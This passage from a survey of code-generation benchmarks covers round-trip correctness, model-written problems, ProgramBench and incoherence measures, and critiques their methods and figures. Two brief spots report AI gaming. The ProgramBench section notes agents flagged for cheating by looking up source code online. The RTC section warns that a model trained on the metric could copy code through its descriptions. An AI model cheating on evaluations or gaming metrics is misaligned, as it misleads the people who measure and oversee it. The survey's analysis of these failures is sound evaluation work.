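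Li and colleagues had people check 100 builds that the agents had approved. Two were incomplete, and a later step in the pipeline caught both. This is a good result for the software set-up, but it doesn't measure how many tasks are fair. The last stage confirms that the developers' own fix passes, but a different correct fix might still fail. Aggarwal and Hu judged 23% of SWE-bench Verified too strict even after engineers had vetted it, and automatically mined tasks are probably no better. The filter for unreliable descriptions removes vague issues, but a clear issue can still omit a function name that the tests import.

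Zhang and colleagues found that OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run the same way on both benchmarks, solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks. They suspect that models have overfitted to the older benchmark, but the gap may also arise because engineers removed many unsolvable tasks from Verified and nobody did so for the new set. Familiarity with the projects explains little of the gap, because the agent solved 23.0% of the new tasks from SWE-bench's own repositories and 18.9% of the rest. The experiment can't separate the other possible causes.

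### Problems, solutions and tests written by a model

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, at Tencent, had DeepSeek models write every part of 3,920 problems in 20 languages. LiveCodeBench had 1,100 problems by then. They produced the solution first and the specification last:

1. DeepSeek-V3 takes a piece of real code from GitHub and rewrites it as a self-contained solution. It also writes up to three simple inputs to show in the problem and at least seven harder ones to hide.
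2. A sandbox runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs, which the model turns into tests.
3. The model writes a problem description from the solution and the tests. It has to follow rules, such as naming every function that the tests call.
4. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempts each problem ten times. The pipeline drops any problem that it solves every time, which removed 25% of the Python ones.
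5. DeepSeek-R1 compares each description with its tests and rejects mismatches. The pipeline then samples from what is left so that the set covers many kinds of task.

Running the solution gives more reliable answers than asking a model to predict them. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with predicted answers as circular, because judging the tests requires correct code and judging the code requires correct tests. The paper calls a test misleading if wrong programs pass it more often than correct ones. For example, if a model wrongly treats 1 as prime, its `is_prime` function returns True for 1 and its test expects True, so the wrong program passes and a correct one fails.

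Sun and colleagues reduce the effect of incorrect tests by giving more weight to tests that agree with the rest. With about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, this picked a correct program for 84.2% of HumanEval problems, compared with 80.5% when every test counted equally. Because the weights depend on agreement, the method would probably still miss a mistake that most of the tests share.

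Models also struggle to write checks from documentation. In *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025), GPT-4o wrote conditions that should hold after a Java method runs, based on the method's description and the surrounding code. Its first attempt matched the intended behaviour only 45% of the time.

AutoCodeBench avoids wrong predictions, but a bug in the solution still ends up in the expected answers. The model writes the description last, so it may describe what the code actually does, and then the bug is harmless. If it instead describes what the code was meant to do, correct programs fail the tests.

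Six professional annotators checked a sample in six languages and judged 87.6% of the problems valid. The share of invalid problems ranged from 6.7% in Shell to 16.5% in Python. The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that omits a class name the tests use. SWE-bench, whose tests are written by humans, has the same fault.

The true rate is probably higher. The annotators worked from DeepSeek-R1's review of each item, assumed the description was correct, and didn't treat tests as faulty for missing some edge cases. They also checked only languages for which the model had written problems directly. For the other 14 languages, the pipeline translated spare problems, such as from C++ to Rust or from Shell to Perl. Translation introduced many faults in the older Swift benchmarks.

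A DeepSeek benchmark may also favour DeepSeek models. Chou and colleagues tracked five models' scores on 3,600 candidate problems as the filters removed items.

| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After DeepSeek-R1's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
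| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from its own review, 7.5 points, but Gemini gained 7.0 and o3 gained 6.8. Removing easy problems hurt DeepSeek-V3 more than it hurt o3, so o3 moved ahead. Chou and colleagues conclude that the bias towards DeepSeek is minimal.

The table supports that conclusion for the filters but not for the writing of the problems. DeepSeek-V3 wrote every problem in the first column, so any advantage from a familiar style or shared misreadings is already present there. Measuring that advantage would require a second set of problems written from the same code by another company's model. But the bias can't be overwhelming, since Claude Opus 4 came first on the finished benchmark with 52.4%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 50.2%.

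### An existing program as the oracle

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) takes its correct answers from real software. The model receives a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation. It must write new source code, in any language, that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks include small command-line tools as well as the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The original programs have a median of 8,635 lines of code, and nearly all are written in Rust, Go, C or C++.

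An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the tasks from public repositories. It compiled each program, then explored it and wrote tests of its visible behaviour. One test for zstd, a compression tool, compresses random bytes, changes one byte of the result and checks that zstd reports the damage. The agent measured which lines of the original code its tests ran and wrote more tests for the lines they had missed. A final filter kept only tests that the real program passes every time and that a dummy program fails.

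The result is 248,853 tests, about a fifth of them adapted from the projects' own. On a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' tests. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because many projects have no tests that run the whole program. On 12 projects that do, the agent's tests ran 62% of the lines and the developers' ran 66%.

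Yang and colleagues capped the agent's spending at $9 per task, so model use for the whole benchmark cost at most $1,800. This excludes the researchers' time, but it is far less than the roughly $50,000 estimated earlier for 150 hand-written tasks.

The method also removes most unstated requirements, because the model can find any expected output by running the program. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command or option. In five tasks the output could plausibly depend on details such as decimal rounding, but they found no test that checked them.

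Bugs in the original program become requirements too, since the benchmark treats whatever the program does as correct. The tests could also favour Claude models, because a Claude model wrote them. The tests can't contain that model's mistakes about the right output, but other Claude models may think of trying the same inputs. Three Claude models had the highest average scores, passing 48.5% to 52.0% of tests, and GPT-5.4 came next at 38.3%. Effort could also explain the gap, since GPT-5.4 took only 16 steps per task on average while Claude Opus 4.6 took 260.

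None of the nine models in the May 2026 study passed every test for any program, so the study couldn't measure how often a faulty copy passes them all.

*ProgramBench Vetted* lists problems that Vetto found in its audit of the released tasks, including duplicate tests, faulty environments and ways to cheat. The company has an interest in finding fault with the original benchmark. Duplicate tests distort partial scores because a model earns credit several times for one behaviour. Vetto made its own set of 50 tasks, for which human reviewers choose the programs, settle ambiguous cases and make the final decisions. This restores some of the labour that the automatic pipeline had removed.

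### New domains and protection against leaks

A method can make new domains cheaper and do little against contamination, or the reverse.

| Source of right answers | New domains | Protection against leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | none beyond algorithms | strong, for problems newer than the model |
| Mined repository tasks | wherever public projects have issues and tests | good for new fixes, though the project's older code is public |
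| Model-written problems | any code that runs in a sandbox | partial, because the starting code is public |
| Existing programs | programs that run offline and give repeatable output | weak, because the source code is often years old |

Mining repositories covers more kinds of software than contests do, but the mix of tasks depends on developers' habits. In the first SWE-bench-Live release, 136 of the 1,319 tasks come from Conan, a tool for managing C and C++ packages, while 87 come from the eight repositories that Zhang and colleagues class as scientific. Six tasks test battery simulation, all from the PyBaMM library, and anyone who wants more has to wait for its developers to fix more bugs.

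ProgramBench has a similar limit. It includes GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules. Nobody had to know any chemistry to add it, but its tests mostly check command-line options, file formats and text output, so a model could do well on them with little ability to simulate molecules. Scientists wrote SciCode's tests, which therefore compare results with known physics. Agents can collect tasks in a specialised domain with little human labour, but the tests may not measure the specialised skill.

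Model-written problems are the easiest to aim at a chosen domain, since the pipeline can start from any code. Chou and colleagues started from a filtered collection of GitHub code, which many models have also trained on. Because the wording is new, a search for copied text won't find a match, but the logic may still be in the models' training data. Developers can run the pipeline again whenever a problem set leaks, which would take computing time and another check by annotators.

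Public source code is a bigger concern for ProgramBench, where a model might remember SQLite's code. Yang and colleagues tested this by making models write in a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, while three GPT models improved by 4.2 points each and the others hardly changed. Claude's drop is consistent with recalled code, but a less suitable language could also explain it. The GPT models' improvement suggests that the choice of language matters by itself.

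Solutions can leak through the internet as well as through a model's memory. In a trial with internet access, a panel of nine model judges flagged 20% to 36% of the runs by the three stronger models as cheating, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so Yang and colleagues cut off internet access instead of trying to detect cheating afterwards.

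All four methods depend on existing material that a computer can run, so they suit popular languages and public tools. Code for an X-ray beamline has no programming contests to draw on, and a mined test or model-written solution could not produce an answer without the instrument or a simulator like the one van der Vleuten and colleagues built.

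## Round-trip correctness: describing code and rebuilding it

Open-source projects contain plenty of tested code, but little of it comes with a description that could serve as a benchmark task. Mined benchmarks such as SWE-bench can only use changes for which somebody wrote an issue. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) proposed having the model write the missing description. The model describes a piece of existing code, a program deletes that code, and the model rebuilds it from its own description. *Round-trip correctness* (RTC) is the rate at which the rebuilt code passes the project's tests.

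RTC needs no hand-made specification, but it still relies on the project's original code as a reference solution and on the project's tests as an oracle.

The idea comes from property-based testing, in which a programmer checks that a program obeys a general rule instead of checking individual answers. For a compression tool, one such rule is that decompressing a compressed file must return the original. The 2021 Codex paper tested a similar method, but used it to choose among programs Codex had written for a HumanEval problem, whereas RTC scores the model. The method picked the program from which a docstring-writing model was most likely to produce the original docstring. This worked better than picking at random but worse than picking the program with the highest average log-probability.

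### One round trip, step by step

For code in a software project, a round trip has five steps:

1. A program picks a region, meaning one or more consecutive statements that the project's tests run.
2. The model reads the region and the code around it, and describes the region in at most 128 characters.
3. A program deletes the region and puts a TODO comment with the description in its place.
4. The model writes code to replace the comment. It can see the surrounding code but not the original region.
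5. The project's tests run on the result, and the round trip succeeds if they all pass.

Allamanis and colleagues sampled three descriptions of each region at a fairly high temperature (0.8) to get different wordings. They then sampled one rebuilt version of the code from each description at a low temperature (0.1).

One of the paper's examples comes from more-itertools, a Python library for working with sequences. The function `unique_in_window` goes through a sequence and returns only the items that haven't appeared recently. It keeps the most recent items in a fixed-size window and counts how often each one occurs there. The deleted region runs only when the window is full. It lowers the oldest item's count by one, or removes the count if it was 1.

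Gemini Pro described this region in three ways:

- The first description explains how to update the count but leaves out the condition that the window must be full. The rebuilt code tries to remove an item on the very first step, when the window is empty, and crashes.
- The second includes the condition. The rebuilt code removes the oldest item from the window, while the original only reads it. The result is the same, because adding a new item to a full window pushes out the oldest one anyway.
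- The third gives a wrong formula for the oldest item's position and doesn't mention the counts. The rebuilt line fails on an empty window because it divides by zero.

One of the three descriptions led to equivalent code, so RTC for this region is 1/3. Allamanis and colleagues picked the example because its errors are typical. They often saw descriptions that left out an important part of the logic.

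### The formula and the forward lift

Let x be the original code, y a description and x̂ the rebuilt code. M stands for the model when it describes code, and M⁻¹ for the model when it rebuilds code, which in practice is the same model with a different prompt. The function sim(x̂, x) measures whether the two pieces of code are equivalent. Here it is 1 if x̂ passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Then

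$$\text{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\right]\right].$$

The inner part is the chance that one particular description leads to working code, and the outer part averages this over all the descriptions the model might write. Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so the researchers sample a number N_f of descriptions and N_b rebuilt versions of each, and take the share that succeed:

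$$\text{RTC}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b} \sum_{y} \sum_{\hat{x}} \text{sim}(\hat{x}, x).$$

In the more-itertools example, N_f is 3, N_b is 1, and the estimate is (0 + 1 + 0)/3. A model's overall score is the average over all regions.

A round trip can also succeed when the description is useless. If the code around the gap contains a function called `is_palindrome` that takes a string and returns true or false, a model hardly needs a description to fill it in. The *forward lift* corrects for this by subtracting the success rate with an empty description, written ε, which is just a comment such as "TODO: Implement.":

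$$L(x) = \text{RTC}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(\varepsilon)}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\right].$$

A positive lift means the model's descriptions help it rebuild the code. A lift near zero means either that the descriptions add nothing or that the code was obvious from its surroundings. A negative lift suggests that the descriptions mislead the model.

### Agreement with ordinary benchmark scores

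If RTC measures coding ability, it should rank models roughly as pass@1 does. Allamanis and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and on ARCADE, the benchmark for data analysis in notebooks. For HumanEval, they removed the docstring and had the model describe the reference solution, then rebuild the function from that description. For ARCADE, the model described one step of a notebook and rebuilt it with the earlier steps as context.

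| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval RTC | Forward lift | ARCADE pass@1 | ARCADE RTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 3.3 | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 9.8 | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 3.7 | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 20.7 | 25.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 | 18.3% | 11.1% |
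| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 24.8% | 15.1% |

The Pearson correlation between RTC and pass@1, which measures how close the points come to a straight line, is 0.96 on both benchmarks. The paper also reports Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models, of 0.90 on HumanEval and 0.81 on ARCADE, but these values match Kendall's tau, a different measure of rank agreement. Spearman's coefficient computed from the table is slightly higher, at 0.96 for HumanEval and 0.93 for ARCADE. RTC and pass@1 order one pair of models differently on HumanEval and two pairs on ARCADE.

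RTC is about half as high as pass@1, partly because HumanEval's docstrings contain worked examples, which the models' descriptions usually lack. The descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete.

The lift can distinguish models with similar RTC. Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* have almost the same RTC on HumanEval, at 18.9% and 18.3%. Subtracting the lift from these scores gives the share of functions each model rebuilt without a description, which is 15.2% for Gemini Nano 2 and only 8.5% for PaLM 2-S*. PaLM 2-S* therefore gained much more from its own descriptions.

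With only seven models, a correlation of 0.96 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong but not precisely measured. The models' HumanEval scores also range from 19.5% to 75.6%, and almost any sensible coding test would rank the strongest above the weakest. Ranking similar models is harder. Across ten repeats of the HumanEval experiment, the standard deviation of RTC was 1.11 points, so the 0.6-point RTC gap between Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* could easily be chance. On pass@1, PaLM 2-S* is 4.2 points ahead.

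Larger models tend to score higher on both RTC and pass@1, so size alone could make the two measures agree. Allamanis and colleagues answer that the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters, yet RTC still ranks them in the same order as pass@1. This is only weak evidence, because two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

They conclude that RTC reflects how models perform in the real world, which is more than the experiment shows. The experiment compares RTC with pass@1 on two benchmarks. Both measures use the same problems and tests, so a weak test would raise both scores. Their conclusion also assumes that the agreement between the measures holds in other domains. Researchers could check this with little extra work on benchmarks such as SciCode, which already have specifications, reference solutions and tests.

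### Fifty-eight Python projects

RTC's main advantage is that it can be used on code for which nobody has written tasks. Allamanis and colleagues collected 77 openly licensed Python projects whose tests all passed, including web frameworks, a database, a command-line chess game and an encryption library. A program sampled regions of 32 to 384 characters from each project and deleted them one at a time. The researchers discarded the roughly 40% of regions whose deletion changed no test result, then dropped any project with fewer than 80 regions left. This produced 5,961 regions from 58 projects. The models could see at most 1,024 characters of surrounding code, so that models able to read longer inputs had no advantage.

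The scores of Gemini Nano 2 and Gemini Pro varied widely between projects. Both models scored very well on TheAlgorithms, a collection of textbook algorithms written for teaching, and lowest on Jedi, a library that analyses Python code for autocompletion. Their scores across projects correlated at 0.75, so a project that was hard for one was usually hard for the other. The average lift was 7.0 points for Nano 2 and 21.5 for Pro, both higher than on HumanEval, where function names and signatures often reveal the task.

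This is good evidence that one HumanEval score hides large differences between kinds of code, but weaker evidence about which domains are difficult. With about 100 regions per project, each project's score has a 95% margin of up to ten points either way, so projects with similar scores may not really differ. Projects with lenient tests also get higher scores. 1,024 characters may be enough to understand a sorting algorithm but not a method in jedi that depends on classes in other files. The models may also remember some of these popular projects from training, which would raise their scores. Comparing two models on the same project is safer than comparing two projects, because both models face the same tests and context.

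Nobody seems to have repeated the 58-project study on newer models. The two Gemini models it tested are far behind current ones, so its scores are of historical interest.

### Describing and repeating an edit

Programmers spend much of their time changing existing code, and Allamanis and colleagues adapted the method to test code editing. The model receives the old and new versions of a piece of code and describes the change. Then it receives only the old version and its own description, and must produce the new version. They used 1,000 examples from CodeReviewer, a collection of GitHub changes in nine languages. Each change comes with a reviewer's comment, which can serve as a human-written description. There were no tests for these examples, so the result had to match the real new version exactly.

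| | Gemini Nano 2 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match from the model's own description (RTC) | 5.2% | 12.9% |
| Forward lift | 4.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Exact match from the reviewer's comment | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| Text similarity of the rebuilt code (BLEU) | 72.3% | 73.7% |

BLEU hardly separates the two models because an edit usually leaves most of the code unchanged, so even a model that changes nothing scores well. Exact match separates them, but it rejects any correct edit that is written differently. It also favours short edits. For Gemini Nano 2, outputs with a non-zero RTC averaged 303 characters, compared with 454 for the rest.

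Allamanis and colleagues argue that RTC is more reliable here than the reviewers' comments, which sometimes have little to do with the change. In one example, the comment asks for a check that the program JMeter has finished, but the edit only replaces `localhost` with `127.0.0.1`. All three of Gemini Pro's descriptions of that edit were accurate and were enough to rebuild the right code. Over the whole sample, though, both models produced the right edit more often from the comments than from their own descriptions, so the comments must contain a good deal of useful information. The experiment can't show which measure is better, because it compares only two models and both measures rank Gemini Pro first.

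### Weak tests, coupled skills and recited code

RTC depends on the quality of the tests. A test suite that fails when a whole region is missing may still pass when a rebuilt region gets a special case wrong. The 40% of regions that could be removed without a test failing, even though the tests ran them, suggest that many projects have weak tests.

This problem is easier to fix here than in most benchmarks because researchers can run the original code to generate more tests, as EvalPlus does with reference solutions. That works well for functions that take numbers or lists but is much harder for a web framework. If a project has no tests, Allamanis and colleagues suggest generating some automatically or falling back on text comparison, though the editing experiment shows the drawbacks of comparing text.

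RTC avoids one fault of SWE-bench, whose tests often check details that the issue doesn't mention. In a round trip, the model has read the original code, so it has seen everything the tests could fairly check. Leaving out a necessary detail is an error in its description, unless the length limit forced the omission.

A low RTC doesn't show whether the model described the code badly or couldn't build what it had described, which matters to anyone interested in only one of these skills. Using a different model for each step would not necessarily help, because poor descriptions from one model would lower the score of another that writes code well. Allamanis and colleagues therefore use one model for both steps and recommend the forward lift as a rough measure of the descriptions.

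*InverseCoder* (2024) shows how easily the skills of describing code and writing it get mixed up. It introduces a code model of the same name and compares it with the models it was built from. On MBPP+, each model wrote a program, summarised it as a new task and then solved that task. InverseCoder's second program agreed with its first more often than the original models' did, which the paper takes as a sign that the original models have a larger gap between writing code and summarising it. But a model that only became better at writing code from summaries would also improve on this measure.

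A model could also get a perfect RTC score without understanding the code, by copying it into the description and then copying it back out. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely in models trained in the usual ways, but warn that it could arise naturally if developers trained a model to maximise RTC.

The 128-character limit only partly closes this loophole. It prevents a model from copying out a region of 384 characters, but a region of 32 to 128 characters fits in full. The limit also seems to have been loosely applied, since two of the three descriptions printed for the more-itertools example are 136 and 150 characters long. The third is little more than a line of code. Allamanis and colleagues report that such literal, low-level descriptions are more common for short regions. Researchers could reject any description that shares a long run of tokens with the code, but this might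 also reject some that have to name several variables.

The limit exists partly to stop wordy models from gaining an advantage, but it is only half the average length of HumanEval's prompts, which is very roughly 270 characters. A model that understands every special case in a region may not have room to mention them all, so RTC partly measures how well a model summarises. The researchers didn't test how much other limits would change the scores or rankings.

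### When the round trip repairs the code

RTC treats the original code as correct, but real code has bugs. In *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024) put faulty Java code through a round trip to see whether the faults would disappear. They did not tell the models to look for bugs. For each faulty method, a model wrote five English descriptions and then two new versions of the method from each description.

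GPT-4 produced versions that passed all the tests for 100 of the 164 bugs in HumanEval-Java, a set based on HumanEval's problems. The researchers read these versions and judged 97 correct. Across four sets of bugs, round trips also fixed 46 that models specially trained for repair had missed, although the best repair tools still fix more bugs overall. Translating the code into another programming language and back hardly ever worked. It fixed at most five of the 164 HumanEval-Java bugs, probably because the translation models, which were older and smaller, copied the faulty logic.

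Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues attribute the repairs to the models' tendency to produce typical code. Most of the code that models learn from has no bug in any given place, so a model that rebuilds code from a loose description tends to write the usual, correct version. Memory could also play a part. Some rebuilt programs called a helper function that the description hadn't mentioned, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the models had seen the problems before.

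The repairs show that a round trip can succeed even when the description is wrong. StarCoderBase described a faulty method as returning a number's largest prime factor, which the programmer had intended but the method didn't do. The model may have just read the method's name, `largest_prime_factor`. It then wrote a correct program from that description. In other cases the name misled the models. The code for a problem named `correct_parenthesis` handled only round brackets, but one model's output checked several kinds.

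Whether a repair should count as a success depends on what the score is for. A programmer reviewing unfamiliar code needs to know what it does, including its faults, so a model that describes the intended behaviour without mentioning the bug is less useful. Someone who wants working software would prefer the repaired version. RTC with tests doesn't score repairs consistently. If the tests never trigger the bug, the faithful copy and the repaired version both pass. If the developers wrote a test that expects the faulty result, only the faithful copy passes. The repair always fails an exact-match comparison.

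### IdentityChain and longer loops

*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced IdentityChain, which makes similar round trips but starts from a human-written specification. The model writes a program, describes it, writes a second program from the description, and so on for five rounds. After the first program, IdentityChain replaces the function's name with `func`, which removes the kind of hint that `largest_prime_factor` gave.

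Each program must give the same output as the previous one on every test input, whether or not that output is correct. If both programs fail, their error messages must match. A model that makes a mistake, then describes and repeats it faithfully, therefore counts as self-consistent. A stricter score also requires the first program to be correct. The oracle for consistency is the model's own earlier program. This is similar to incoherence, a measure that compares several programs written for the same task.

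Min and colleagues tested 13 models on HumanEval+ and MBPP. The table shows the four strongest on HumanEval+.

| Model | pass@1 | Same outputs through five rounds | Same outputs and a correct first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 76.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.6% | 27.6% | 20.2% |

GPT-4 was only 3 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 but almost 26 points more consistent. Min and colleagues conclude from such cases that consistency is a separate quality from accuracy. Allamanis and colleagues contrast this with RTC, which they found correlates strongly with accuracy.

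The two findings are compatible. Across all 13 models on HumanEval+, pass@1 and consistency after one round correlate at about 0.94, nearly as strongly as pass@1 and RTC. The two measures identify the same models as generally strong or weak, but they can differ sharply on a particular pair. RTC may also differ from pass@1 in this way, but a study of seven models has few close pairs where this would show.

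IdentityChain also includes a rare check of whether a successful round trip means that the description was right. Min and colleagues had people judge whether each of GPT-3.5's descriptions matched its program. These judgments had a moderate correlation of 0.46 with how well the outputs of the original and rebuilt programs matched, compared with 0.18 for CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. Human judgments and output matches disagreed partly because the judges rejected descriptions that were right in words but contained a wrong worked example. A round-trip score is therefore a rough guide to the quality of a model's descriptions and shouldn't replace reading some of them.

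The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is the EvaLooop framework, from *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). It starts from MBPP+ specifications and continues for up to ten rounds, but it runs the benchmark's tests in every round and stops as soon as a program fails. The paper mistakenly criticizes RTC for treating a successful trip from prompt to code to summary as a sign that the code is right. RTC starts from existing code and tests what the model rebuilds.

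In one of its examples, the task is to check whether a list of numbers is a run of consecutive integers without duplicates. By the fifth round, the description written by OpenAI's o3-mini no longer mentioned duplicates, and its program accepted lists that contained them. Fang and colleagues present this description as equivalent to the earlier one and blame the programming step, but the error came from the describing step, which dropped the condition.

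They tested 96 models. Over ten rounds, the share of tasks with a working program fell by between 2.65 and 47.62 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 came first, o3 seventh and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24th. Most models changed rank compared with pass@1, by 6.9 places on average, but fewer than one in ten pairs of models swapped order. The share of swapped pairs is the better measure, because ranks change easily when so many models are close together. It suggests that round-trip scores also agree with ordinary scores for models from 2025. Some of this agreement is built in, however, because a model that fails a task in the first round earns nothing for it.

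Another variant, *ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025), needs no descriptions of code. It has a model rewrite a program and then reverse the change, and compares the program's outputs before and after. A language model writes the starting programs and the test inputs, so nobody has to write a specification, a reference solution or expected outputs. A model could do well by making only superficial changes.

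### RoundTripCodeEval

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, return to the compression rule that inspired RTC. Despite its similar name, their benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, tests a different skill, which is whether a model can work out what a compression program does. The model has to predict exact results without running anything, and it doesn't write code.

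The benchmark has 250 inputs, such as repeated patterns, log entries and small tables, and four compression algorithms. The simplest is run-length encoding, which replaces repeated characters with a count, so that "aaab" becomes three a's and one b. Each input leads to four tasks:

| The model receives | The model must predict |
|---|---|
| the original text and the compression code | the compressed result |
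| the compressed result and the decompression code | the original text |
| the original text and the decompression code | the compressed result |
| the compressed result and the compression code | the original text |

In the last two tasks the model has to reason backwards, because the code it receives does the opposite of what it needs.

Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts was exactly right. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, did best, solving 53% to 67% of the run-length tasks, depending on the direction. On arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1, it solved 27.6% of the compression tasks but only 2.3% of the decompression tasks. No model compressed any input correctly with Huffman coding, which gives frequent characters shorter codes.

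The researchers also had models criticise and revise their own answers. The first revision helped, but later ones added little. They then trained QwQ-32B on worked traces of the algorithms. Run-length compression rose from 57.6% to 80.0% and arithmetic compression from 27.6% to 78.6%, but arithmetic decompression reached only 30.8% and Huffman compression stayed at zero. The test sets were probably very small, since 78.57% and 30.77% match 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 13.

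Maveli and colleagues conclude that current models can't keep track of an algorithm's state well enough to run it in both directions. Their results support this only for open models of up to 33 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026. Programmers also rarely need this skill, because they can run the code. The benchmark's strength is that the compression programs compute every expected answer, so scores don't depend on vague descriptions or lenient tests, and anyone can generate new inputs. RTC lacks that certainty, but it measures work closer to ordinary programming.

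## Incoherence: comparing a model's programs with one another

Round-trip correctness still relies on existing code and its tests. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs neither. The model writes several programs from the same specification, and a harness runs them on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. For example, if one `is_prime` function returns True for 1 and another returns False, anyone can tell that the model made a mistake without knowing whether 1 is prime.

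*Incoherence* is the probability that two programs sampled from a model for the same task give different outputs on the same input. Measuring it requires a specification and inputs, but no reference solution or expected outputs.

### Why disagreement implies error

Let d be a specification, Π a program that the model writes for it, and f* the correct function. X is a random input of the kind the program would normally receive. The *pointwise error* is the chance that the program's output on X is wrong:

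$$\mathcal{E}(d) = P\left(\Pi(X) \neq f^*(X)\right).$$

Pointwise error penalizes rare failures less than pass@1 does. A program that fails on 1 input in 100 adds little to the pointwise error, but pass@1 counts it as a complete failure if the tests include that input.

Incoherence replaces the correct function with a second program, sampled independently from the same model:

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = P\left(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\right).$$

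Valentin and colleagues prove that incoherence is at most twice the error. If Π₁ and Π₂ give different outputs on X, they can't both match f*(X), so at least one of them is wrong there. The chance of a disagreement is therefore no greater than the chance that Π₁ is wrong plus the chance that Π₂ is wrong. Both programs come from the same model, so each of these chances equals the error:

$$\mathcal{I}(d) \leq P\left(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)\right) + P\left(\Pi_2(X) \neq f^*(X)\right) = 2\,\mathcal{E}(d).$$

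Half the incoherence is thus a lower bound on the error. Suppose a model writes a correct program 70% of the time and the same wrong program, which fails on every input, the other 30%. Its error is 0.30. Two of its programs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Someone who knew only the incoherence could conclude that the error is at least 0.21, but couldn't tell this model from one that writes the wrong program 70% of the time, which also has an incoherence of 0.42.

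Suppose the model always writes the same wrong program. Its error is 1, but its incoherence is 0 because its programs are all the same. The inequality still holds, but the incoherence does not reveal the error.

Programs are more likely to make the same mistake on tasks with only two possible answers, such as `is_prime`. Two programs that are both wrong on an input must give the same output, so programs disagree only when some are right and others are wrong.

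### Ten programs and a thousand inputs

Valentin and colleagues estimate incoherence for each task in four steps:

1. The model writes ten programs from the specification at a temperature of 0.6.
2. A simple program makes 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs, much as EvalPlus does.
3. For each input, the harness picks two of the ten programs at random, runs both and compares their outputs.
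4. The share of inputs with different outputs is the estimate.

The researchers used the reference solutions only to measure the true error for comparison. They started from hand-made test inputs, but suggest that a language model or an automatic search could supply these instead.

The random choice pairs a program with itself one time in ten, which can't produce a disagreement, so the estimate is about a tenth too low on average. Running only two programs per input also misses some rare faults. If one of the ten programs is wrong on 1% of inputs and the others are right, a test on 1,000 inputs will miss the fault about one time in six. Running all ten programs on every input would almost never miss such a fault, and it would add only computing time, which costs little compared with querying the model.

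Valentin and colleagues also calculate that 299 comparisons give a 95% chance of catching an incoherence of 1% or more. This guarantee applies to the model only if each comparison uses two new programs, which takes 598 programs per task. If the comparisons reuse the same ten programs, the guarantee applies only to those ten.

### Results for 16 models

The evaluation covered 16 models, from small open ones to Claude 4 Opus, on HumanEval and the 426 verified MBPP problems. A task counted as faulty if any checked output differed from the reference solution's, and as detected if two programs were also observed to disagree. The table gives averages over the models.

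| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 11% |
| Incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Faulty tasks detected | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

The detection rates are measured per task. A rate of two-thirds doesn't mean that the method identified two-thirds of the wrong programs, because a disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong.

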